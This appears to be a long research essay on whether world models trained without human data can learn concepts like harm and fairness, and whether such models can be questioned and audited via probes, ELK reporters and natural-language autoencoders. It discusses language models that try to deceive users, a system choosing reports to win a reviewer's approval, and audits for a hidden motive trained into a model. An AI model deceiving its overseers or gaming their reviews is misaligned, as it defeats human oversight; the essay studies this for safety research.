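So a model can derive much of the concept "chair" from a crude body and some mechanics. People still had to decide to test sitting, and they supplied the target posture. The method would also classify a suitably shaped tree stump as a chair. Most people would say a stump becomes a chair only when somebody carves it or puts it on a porch for sitting on. That depends on the stump's purpose, which can't be determined from how a body falls onto it.

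Money needs more than bodies and purposes. Suppose a fisher wants bread, a baker wants cloth and a weaver wants fish. No two of them can make a direct swap that suits both. But if the baker takes fish for bread and then trades the fish to the weaver for cloth, all three get what they want, and fish has served as money. The economists Kiyotaki and Wright studied a three-good economy like this one and found stable patterns of trade in which everyone accepts one of the goods as payment, and others in which everyone accepts a token that is useless in itself. *Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2009) objects that this shows only that such patterns can last, and does not explain how traders would reach them from barter.

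*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) reports that in several simulations, traders adopted a useful good as their usual means of payment, but that tokens with no use of their own fit awkwardly into these models. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to trade apples for bananas, with some help from an environment designed for trading. The researchers left the origin of money to future work.

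A model could therefore learn the general role of a means of payment from traders who are nothing like people, but it couldn't learn which objects have that role on Earth by examining them. One evening in November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The paper and ink were the same the next morning, but what people would accept had changed, and a model would have to observe people or read about them to learn that.

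### Would any social learner discover fairness?

Harm combines several of these difficulties. A model of a river can represent the amount of zinc in the water, but "contaminated" also means that the zinc is bad for somebody. Wentworth conceded in an online discussion that such value-laden words are harder for his hypothesis than words like "edge" or "behind". He wrote that a very different mind might still form the concept to predict people, but it would probably have to model a lot of how people learn.

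The best reason to expect convergence comes from game theory. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In a single game, betrayal always pays better. But suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and the other player will never cooperate again after a betrayal. Cooperating throughout then earns more on average whenever

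3 / (1 − δ) > 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > 1/2. If there is a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperation earns an average of 30 points and betrayal earns 14.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and then ran a second, larger one. The same program, Tit for Tat, won both. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. The argument for cooperation does not depend on the players being human. Two societies with unrelated goals, one devoted to making paperclips and the other to making staples, would both do better with rules against theft. Human moral instincts may have evolved because our ancestors lived in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. If so, other species with similar social lives might have similar instincts.

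But the designers of these games gave each player its own interests from the start, made the players equally powerful, and arranged for them to meet again. In chess, whatever one side wins the other loses, so AlphaZero never had anything to gain from cooperating. A forest model that only predicts sensor readings has no interests. It might learn about exchange from trees, which supply fungi with sugar in return for minerals, but it would have no reason to call a bad exchange unfair.

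Researchers sometimes put the preference for fairness directly into the reward. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind trained groups of agents that earned rewards by collecting apples. The apples grew only if some agents cleaned a river, which earned nothing, and agents that pursued only their own rewards did badly. Groups did better when the researchers penalised some agents for earning more than the others. This shows that a dislike of inequality can help a group, although the agents didn't discover that dislike for themselves.

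Reciprocity also falls well short of morality. Two companies that keep their prices high, each ready to punish the other for a discount, are cooperating in Axelrod's sense, and their customers pay more as a result. Repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, including very unequal ones, so the theory doesn't determine which division is fair. Reciprocity also gives no protection to anyone who can't retaliate, such as an infant or a farm animal. People could be just as unable to retaliate against a much more powerful AI system, so the part of morality that game theory explains best may not be the part they would need most.

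The opposing view is that our moral concepts reflect the history of one primate species. An intelligent species that lived like ants, in colonies of close relatives, might see nothing wrong in sacrificing most of its members. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses the further argument that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that gives us reason to distrust them. If that is right, finding the same values in another social species wouldn't show that they are correct, because the same evolutionary pressures could have led both species to the same mistakes.

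In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) argues that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped what it means to be good, beyond merely imitating human values. From 2016 to 2023 he believed the opposite, because AlphaZero seemed to be strong evidence that a system could become a brilliant strategist without becoming any more moral. He still thinks this is possible, but he now thinks that in practice the most efficient route to strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent.

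His opponent, Gabriel Alfour, replies that neither people nor language models have found such an abstraction. He argues that our moral judgements work close to everyday experience and fail outside it, and that language models give contradictory answers depending on the wording of the question. Davidad admits that the models still often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who has understood calculus but makes mistakes in the exam.

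Even if davidad is right about language models, his argument offers little hope for a model trained without human data. The process he describes depends on human concepts, and a system trained without them would be in the same position as AlphaZero.

### Having the concept and acting on it

Discussions of whether AI systems will "learn human values" often combine three claims:

1. The things people care about, such as trees, children and freedom, are natural abstractions.
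2. Human values themselves are a natural abstraction.
3. A model that has the concept of human values will act on it.

Wentworth's August 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model would predict everything they did, so it must contain their values, but nobody could locate those values in it. The same is true of the trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Real networks have to rely on summaries, and some image networks have a simple internal signal for "tree". Wentworth expected "human" to be a summary of this kind and to include values, much as a model's representation of a tree includes its branching pattern.

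He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that ordinary training would produce a system that acted on it. Overall, he put the chance of this path working at about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

In late 2021, Wentworth explained that his 70 percent estimate had covered both the natural abstraction hypothesis and the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions. By then he put it at 85 percent or more. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures. Two people can share the concept of freedom, for instance, and disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. The 2020 essay makes a broader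 claim, since it refers to human values without distinguishing them from the things people care about.

All these figures are for systems that predict a world with people in it. A forest model's data would contain only traces of them. The model might learn that large, straight trunks disappear in groups, mostly on weekdays, and form a concept of whatever removes them. That concept could describe logging accurately and still resemble the model's concept of a bark beetle, with nothing about wages or houses. Wentworth compares such gaps to those of a culture that has never encountered snow, whose members lack the concept but would recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. A forest model might likewise distinguish people quickly once it had data about them, but learning what is good for them would require much more.

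Getting a system to act on the concept is a separate problem. Wentworth proposed training a predictive system first, then training a second system, with access to the first one's concepts, on examples of what people want. The examples would contain mistakes. If they were rough enough, the second system might fit them most easily by using the first system's concept of human values. If they were too good, it could instead learn to predict the people who wrote them, mistakes included, and if they were too poor, they wouldn't identify any concept. Wentworth acknowledged that there may be no level of quality in between that works.

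One objection is that a system good at predicting people would also have concepts for what various groups *say* about values, and those concepts would fit the examples better than concepts of the values themselves. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the method to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

### Moral concepts under pressure

The convergent abstraction hypothesis suggests how davidad and Alfour could both be partly right. Their debate, published in May 2026, is about Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model whose behaviour convinced some people that it had learned a general concept of good in training. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should hold up when a more capable system relies on it for decisions nobody has faced before. If it is only a product of similar data and pressures, the model's judgements could agree with people's in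 a huge range of ordinary cases but diverge once an optimiser started searching for extremes, as happened with the image classifiers.

Suppose a forest manager wants the people in a nearby village to be well, and an AI system has learned a concept that closely matches their well-being. In every year on record, the villagers have been happiest when many of them were walking in the forest, and the concept partly tracks the number of walkers. The system would do fine choosing between two ordinary planting schemes, but if it could consider any plan at all, it might close the road so that everyone had to walk through the forest to get to work.

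Nobody knows which kind of concept Opus 3 has, and we can't find out from ordinary conversation, because it would behave the same way there with either kind. KataGo's concept of a living group also matched ours in ordinary play, which hid a mismatch even though Go has exact rules and a definite winner. Morality has neither, so a mismatch in moral concepts could go unnoticed for longer.

### The cost of leaving people out

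Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep models of people out of some AI systems, partly so that the systems couldn't learn to please or manipulate their reviewers. But such a system may also lack the concepts needed to specify what it must not do. For example, a forest model trained without human data might recommend a controlled fire to prevent a much larger one. It might correctly forecast that smoke will settle in a valley for three days, but nothing in the model would distinguish a valley with a hospital from an empty one.

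The forester can deal with this by stating the limit in physical terms, such as a maximum density of smoke at the hospital's coordinates. But this only covers the harms she thinks of beforehand, and she might forget about ash in the reservoir or a burial ground beneath the firebreak. A person given the same job wouldn't need the full list, but a system that searches hard for the best plan will tend to use whatever she has left unprotected.

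Another option is to train the model without people and add a description of them later. How much this gives up depends on the description.

| What people add | What the model could then work out | What it would learn about people's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The sensitivity curves of the three cones | Which spectra look the same | Almost nothing |
| A jointed body, digestive enzymes and safe doses | What people can sit on, eat or be poisoned by | Very little |
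| A few thousand examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless" | A rough category that fits the examples | What the labellers notice and what they miss |
| A large library of human writing | Customs, money, fairness and most kinds of harm | What persuades people and what they like to hear |

The physical descriptions are worth including. A table of safe doses would let the model flag the ash in the reservoir, and it would be of little help in flattering a reviewer. But it covers only injury and illness, so it leaves out harms that aren't physical, such as theft, humiliation and the loss of a burial ground.

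Covering the rest with labelled examples depends on the model already having something close to the right concept. Wentworth's method assumes a system that has learned about people and only has to be shown which concept is meant. A model without that background would match the labels to the nearest physical category. If most of the harmful examples involved damaged tissue, the model might classify surgery as harmful and fraud as harmless. More labels would correct those two mistakes, but they would also teach the model more about the labellers, which is the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

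Making the physical description more detailed wouldn't solve this either. Wentworth's molecular simulation contains everything about a person's values, but in a form nobody can read. A system with something approaching that level of detail could predict how a reviewer would react to each possible report and choose the one most likely to win her approval, while still having no usable concept of what would be good for her. It would lose the main benefit of leaving people out and still lack the concept of harm.

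## Whether a human-free world model could be questioned and audited

Suppose a town wants to rid its lake of an invasive mussel, and a company offers a new chemical that kills it. The town consults a model trained only on fifteen years of sensor readings from buoys in several hundred lakes and from test tanks dosed with various substances. The sensors record temperature, acidity, dissolved oxygen, cloudiness and the glow of chlorophyll. People chose the sensors and the substances, but the data contain nothing about fish, drinking water or people. Engineers put the new chemical in a tank and give the model the tank's readings and the planned dose. The town wants to know whether the chemical would harm anyone, but the model only forecasts what each buoy in the lake will record over the next five years.

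### Reading the predicted instruments

The simplest approach is to look at the forecast. If it shows oxygen near the bottom falling below 2 milligrams per litre for a month, a fisheries officer can conclude that most of the fish there will die. She and the model don't need to share any concepts, because she infers the effect on fish herself. The only human data are the choice of instruments and a list of safe limits. This approach takes almost no effort, and anyone can later check the forecast against the buoy measurements.

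This approach misses whatever nobody measures. Suppose the chemical settles at 0.1 micrograms per litre, too little to affect any instrument, but perch concentrate it 20,000-fold. A 250-gram portion of perch then contains half a milligram, as much as 5,000 litres of lake water. The model could correctly predict normal readings from every instrument while people who eat the fish fall ill.

Nothing about the perch affects a reading, so nothing in training would have led the model to represent it. A better question wouldn't have helped, because no method can extract information the model doesn't contain, and someone has to test the fish to get it.

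No instrument counts water fleas, but they eat algae, so if the chemical kills them, the algae multiply and the oxygen and chlorophyll levels change. A model that forecasts oxygen well therefore probably has to keep track of something like the number of water fleas. Other methods of questioning try to extract this kind of hidden information.

### Fitting a probe

A biologist could count water fleas with a net on 300 days, then fit a linear probe that predicts the count from the model's representation of each day. This takes a season or two of fieldwork and almost no computing. If the probe works on days it wasn't fitted to, the town can apply it to the forecast and estimate how many fleas will survive.

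The town cares more about whether the water will be safe to drink, but a probe for that is riskier. Its labels would come from the water company's laboratory. If nearly all the unsafe days on record fell during blooms of poisonous algae, a probe that only detects blooms would match the labels almost perfectly. The new chemical could poison the water without causing a bloom, and the probe would still rate the water safe. To prevent this, the biologist needs examples of harmless blooms and of clear but contaminated water, and she has to suspect the problem before she would know to look for them.

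Her probes, like the chess probes on AlphaZero, find only concepts that someone has listed, and "harm" can't be listed because it depends too much on facts about people. She has to break it into physical parts, such as the concentration of a toxin at the water intake, and fit a probe for each.

### A reporter, and the two things it might learn

Most people would rather question a world model in words. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, analyses how one might train a system to answer such questions. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and put a picture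 of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it without representing the trick somewhere in its calculations.

ARC's report considers adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. For the lake, these might be 2,000 past releases where ecologists worked out what happened to the water fleas. The hope is that a reporter that gets those cases right will also be right about the new chemical.

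Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the model's internal state that tracks the fleas and puts it into words. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted readings to work out what an ecologist would conclude. If the ecologists were right about all 2,000 releases, both give the same answers.

Suppose the new chemical kills the fleas, and the only trace in the readings is that oxygen peaks twenty minutes earlier each day, which no ecologist would connect with fleas. The direct translator's answer is that the fleas died, while the human simulator's answer is that they are fine. The town gains nothing from the human simulator, because an ecologist could have read the forecast and reached the same wrong conclusion. If the ecologists made a few mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator would reproduce them and score better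 in training than the direct translator.

### Why ontology mismatch makes this worse

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would favour the direct translator. One idea was to penalise complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how an ecologist reasons, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's internal state.

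Whether this penalty helps depends on how far apart the two ontologies are. Suppose, with made-up sizes, that imitating an ecologist takes a million numbers. If the lake model has a variable close to "number of water fleas", translating it might take only a thousand, so the penalty favours the translator. If the model instead tracks the lake through thousands of mixed quantities, none of which corresponds to an animal population, translation might take 50 million, so the penalty favours the imitation. ARC's example of such a mismatch is a predictor that represents a room in terms of low-level physics, when someone wants to know how many people are in it.

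Leaving out human data may well make the translation longer, but it also makes the imitation harder to learn. A predictor trained on human writing already contains a lot of information about what people believe, which a reporter could reuse, whereas the lake model contains none. But engineers would lose this advantage if they built the reporter from a language model, which is the easiest way to get fluent answers.

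The other remedies also have weaknesses. Penalising computing time should favour looking up an answer over reasoning it out, but in a very large predictor the lookup could take longer than the reasoning. People could also try to learn what the predictor has learned so they can label harder cases. But this might take far more resources than training the predictor did, just as explaining why a protein folds as it does may be much harder than predicting its shape.

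ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the readings look the same. A bad reporter could still earn the reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations an ecologist would consider possible.

ARC rejects a method as soon as it finds one plausible case where the method fails. Its results therefore show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

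Christiano and colleagues also limit the problem to cases where the model understands the question. They would accept it as sufficient evidence of understanding if the model could predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The lake model can't make such predictions for any word. If its reporter wrongly answers that nobody will be harmed, the model may contain no information about harm. Questions about water fleas are safer, because tracking them is at least useful for the model's predictions.

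### Turning internal activity into text

The main practical progress since then has been on language models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks together. A *verbaliser* turns the numbers inside a language model into a short text, and a *reconstructor* turns that text back into numbers. The researchers score the pair by how much of the original variation survives the round trip:

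share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The networks in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. *LatentQA*, an earlier project, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and its main difficulty was getting examples of activity paired with correct descriptions. The study avoided this problem because nobody had to label what the activity meant.

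The texts seem to describe something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and shifted the model's internal numbers by the difference. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

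The method also helped auditors in a test to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a language model, though they still failed most of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who used the method succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the data that had created the motive. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

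The texts also contain many false details. For example, when the model reads a passage about a Korean dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king who isn't in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that claims are more reliable when they recur across neighbouring words. They could check these claims against the passage, but nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to check claims about that. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of words for each set of numbers it reads.

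Anthropic has nevertheless moved its research in this direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has proved difficult to describe a network's mechanisms completely, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The work has also become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

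### A translator for a model with no language

Both the verbaliser and the reconstructor began as copies of the language model they were meant to explain. A copy of the lake model couldn't write a sentence, so engineers would have to use a separate language model and teach it what the lake model's numbers mean.

Even the copies produced nonsense at first when given internal numbers in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prepared them with another language model's summaries of the passages the original model had been reading. That alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. For the lake, the equivalent would be a written summary of the sensor readings, roughly matching an ecologist's interpretation of them. The verbaliser would therefore start out much like a human simulator.

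Further training would push the verbaliser beyond summarising the readings. If two internal states differ only in whether the fleas are alive, the same summary can't be enough to rebuild both, so the verbaliser has to add something that distinguishes them. Training a reporter only on ecologists' answers creates no such incentive.

But the scoring doesn't require the added words to be true. The verbaliser could add "muddy" whenever the fleas are dead, and the reconstructor would learn to interpret it that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French, and the scores barely fell. That check wouldn't catch a word that consistently has the wrong meaning, because "muddy" would simply become "boueux". This is less of a danger with language models, because both copies start with words already connected to the model's own representations,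 whereas the lake model has no such connections.

The biologist could do a better check by dosing some tanks, netting and counting the fleas, and comparing the counts with the texts. A few hundred such measurements would also give the translator a much better start than matching the two systems without paired examples. That method has so far recovered little more than broad categories when the two systems learned from different kinds of data. The translator could probably work for things people can measure. For anything else, its texts would be guesses, in human vocabulary, about what the model represents.

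Some other tools would give answers in terms of the lake model's outputs, which are sensor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the *Jacobian lens*, which interprets a pattern inside a language model by estimating which words it makes the model more likely to produce. In the lake model, the same calculation would link an internal pattern to, say, a prediction of lower oxygen at buoy 6 in three weeks. This requires no human vocabulary, but an ecologist would still have to work out what causes the drop.

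### Learning the model's own concepts

People could try to learn the model's concepts instead of translating them into human ones. A sparse autoencoder might produce 10,000 unlabeled features. At half an hour each, an expert would need 5,000 hours to interpret them, or nearly three years of full-time work. Ecologists could try to learn the unfamiliar features from examples, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's plans.

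Such a list is usually incomplete. To measure what is missing, one can replace the model's internal numbers with numbers rebuilt from the features and see how much its predictions worsen. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that language models altered this way usually performed like models trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Methods have changed since then, but anyone who interprets the lake model from a list of features should run the same test.

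Knowing a model's features also doesn't reveal how the model combines them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that a network has to pass its many features through a much smaller set of numbers. This creates large weights between unrelated features that may never be active together. An ecologist might find a large weight between "spring thaw" and "copper in the water" and infer a mechanism the model never uses.

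Google DeepMind's interpretability team also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team said it was disappointed with progress on that work, including its own.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can understand most of a network's individual neurons without a sparse autoencoder. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, revisits an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense to people. After ordinary design improvements that kept the model's size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If that holds more widely, engineers might make a lake model more readable by changing its design, without adding any human data.

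The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in language models are also concise enough to describe in words. According to a summary of the results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised one measure of prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

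But both studies used models of photographs or text, where people already have names for much of what the neurons detect. Naming a neuron after its usual behaviour can also hide a rare role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has a different role connected with tornadoes. In a model of a lake, the hidden role might be the one that involves poison.

### Why an audit is harder than a question

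A good probe can answer a specific question about the forecast, such as whether the water fleas will survive. But an audit has to establish that the forecast contains no serious harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of, and twenty probes that find no harm rule out at most twenty harms.

The same difficulty came up in a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a language model's hidden goal. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, keyword searches worked only for people who knew what to look for, and the one team limited to ordinary use of the model failed to find the goal.

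Those auditors had a goal to find. The lake model may have no hidden problem, so its auditor has to decide what a search that finds nothing means. Suppose half of all such models contain a serious hidden problem, and auditors find it 15 percent of the time, the upper end of Anthropic's results. A clean audit then lowers the chance of a problem only from 50 to 46 percent.

A track record provides better evidence, but only about similar cases. If the model's forecasts missed no serious harm in 300 past releases, we can be 95 percent confident that they would miss serious harm in fewer than about 1 percent of similar releases. A new chemical may be too different from the past releases for this estimate to apply.

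Even a very high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description includes everything important, because the score only measures how much of the variation in the numbers the description accounts for. Most of the variation in a lake model probably comes from seasons and weather. A description could account for 99 percent of the total variation and still omit a small signal that the chemical is collecting near the water intake.

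An audit might not need human concepts if a computer could check the model's reasons. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes ARC's plan to explain how a network produces its results and use those explanations to predict when it will start to fail. At present, someone who wants to know how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem has to run it and count its successes. With an explanation, they could calculate the rate from the network's workings. For the lake, a similar explanation might show that the normal readings in the new forecast arise differently from those in past cases. The town would then have reason to stop and investigate, even if nobody could name the difference.

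Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network. He gives ARC roughly a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

### What people can use without understanding it

A model with alien concepts could still be useful, even if nobody can tell what its answers depend on. People already use weather models and chess engines whose internal workings they can't interpret. A forecaster can compare a neural network's prediction of tomorrow's temperature with the temperature measured the next day, and a chess player can try an engine's move and see who wins. In both cases, people can soon measure the result they care about, and they get many chances to discover mistakes.

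The lake model works just as well for predicting next week's oxygen level. The comparison doesn't hold for the new chemical, because the town can release it only once, and the harm might take years to appear and might not show up on any instrument.

It also matters whether a planning program uses the model's forecasts to choose actions. Suppose the program considers 1,000 ways of releasing the chemical. Fifty are safe, 940 would produce abnormal readings, and 10 would leave the chemical in a deep channel that no buoy covers. Picking at random would give a 1 percent chance of choosing one of those ten. A program that accepts only normal readings would pick from the 60 that look safe, which raises the chance to one in six. The forecasts are already correct, so improving them wouldn't help. The program needs information about what the readings leave out.

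| Use of the lake model | What people and the model need to share |
|---|---|
| Predicting oxygen at a buoy next week | Only the instrument |
| Raising an alarm when a reading will pass a limit | The instrument, since people supply the limit |
| Suggesting doses for people to try in tanks | Only the measurements people make afterwards |
| Estimating whether water fleas will survive | One concept, with examples to locate it |
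| Searching for a release that harms nobody | A concept of harm that still works in unusual cases |
| Certifying that a forecast hides no serious harm | Enough to account for everything important in the forecast, or a reliable automatic check of its reasons |

The town could move part of its question up this table by closing off a small bay, releasing the chemical there, and testing the water, mud and perch for two years. That would reveal the half-milligram in each portion of fish without anyone understanding the model, though the town would still have to think of testing the fish.
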